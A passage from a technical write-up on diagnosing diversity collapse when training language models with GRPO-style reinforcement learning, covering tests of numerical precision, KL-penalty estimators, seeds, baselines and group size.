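| Measure variety before reinforcement learning | high at first, then falls | already low | run on Olmo 3 |
| Raise numerical precision | collapse remains | collapse disappears | run on Qwen3-8B |
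| Compare with the KL optimum | policy is narrower than the optimum | policy matches the optimum | run on toy problems |
| Repeat with several seeds | different answers win | the same answer wins | run on small tasks |
| Change only the baseline | variety changes | variety stays the same | run for quantile baselines, roughly for others |
| Enlarge the groups | variety falls more slowly | same loss at the same success rate | follows from the theory |

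**Variety before reinforcement learning.** Comparing samples from the base, fine-tuned and final models on the same prompts at the same temperature, with a separate comparison for correct answers, shows how much variety each training stage removed. If most of the loss came before reinforcement learning, it makes sense to examine the fine-tuning data, which Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing from several different teacher models.

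**Numerical precision.** One test is to calculate log-probabilities and clipping ratios without rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits, changing nothing else. If entropy stops collapsing, rounding was at least part of the cause. If it still collapses, that doesn't prove the baseline is responsible, because other causes remain possible.

When rewards are 1 or 0 and β is small, sampling answers from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones gives nearly the same distribution as the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. If the trained policy is about as varied as the remaining answers, the objective accounts for the loss of variety. If it is much less varied, training has removed more variety than the objective requires.

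With a larger β, the optimal policy still gives some wrong answers. Dymetman relates its success rate μ to the reference model's success rate A:

1/β = ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A) / A)

A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

It is also necessary to check which penalty the code really applies. GRPO normally adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that this estimate is unbiased but its gradient is not. In a one-step problem, its average gradient is that of the forward KL penalty, which has a different optimum:

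π(a) = β × π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For "wedding" and "party" with rewards of 1 and 0.5, an even reference policy and β = 0.001, this optimum gives "party" a probability of 0.1%. The optimum for the usual KL penalty gives it about 10^−217. Some code instead adds the plain log-ratio to the loss. Its average gradient is zero with fresh samples, so a run can report a KL penalty that has no systematic effect.

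Training from the same starting model with several random seeds shows whether the same answer wins each time. If two answers start out equally likely, six runs would all settle on the same one by chance only 3% of the time, so such agreement suggests a systematic cause. In the number-writing experiment, the runs usually settled on "1". By contrast, when Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy that started out uniform, early samples determined which correct output won.

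If runs with different seeds collapse onto different answers, chance is affecting the result, and a low or noisy baseline may be amplifying its effect. A biased baseline can make every run collapse onto the same answer, so the baseline has to be checked for bias before this test.

One way to test the baseline alone is to train with the leave-one-out baseline unchanged, with 0.1 added, and with 0.1 subtracted. All runs should use the same prompts, group size, clipping and number of updates, and none should divide the advantages by the standard deviation. With fresh samples and plain gradient steps, all three versions have the same average update. If the variety of their outputs still differs by more than it does between seeds, the cause must be the noise of the updates or the way the optimiser and clipping treat them. Repeating the comparison with plain gradient steps and one update per batch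 would separate these explanations.

**Larger groups** reduce the variance of each prompt's update. Going from 8 to 64 answers per prompt, with the same number of prompts, cuts it by a factor of about eight. Chance drift should then take about eight times as many updates to remove an answer, while a loss caused by the average update should hardly change. The runs need comparing at the same success rate, because a policy that has learned more will also have lost more answers. Slower collapse in larger groups doesn't show that the baseline was responsible, since larger groups reduce both the noise from sampling answers and the noise in their mean reward.

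In the earlier example, "wedding" and "party" are equally good and start at 30% and 20%. At the KL optimum, "wedding" is still 1.5 times as likely as "party". Plain gradient training without noise raises that ratio to 4.8 by the time the worthless third word has fallen to 1%, whatever the seed. If the ratio varies widely between seeds and "party" sometimes ends up more likely, noise has affected the outcome, and it makes sense to try a baseline closer to the policy's average reward.
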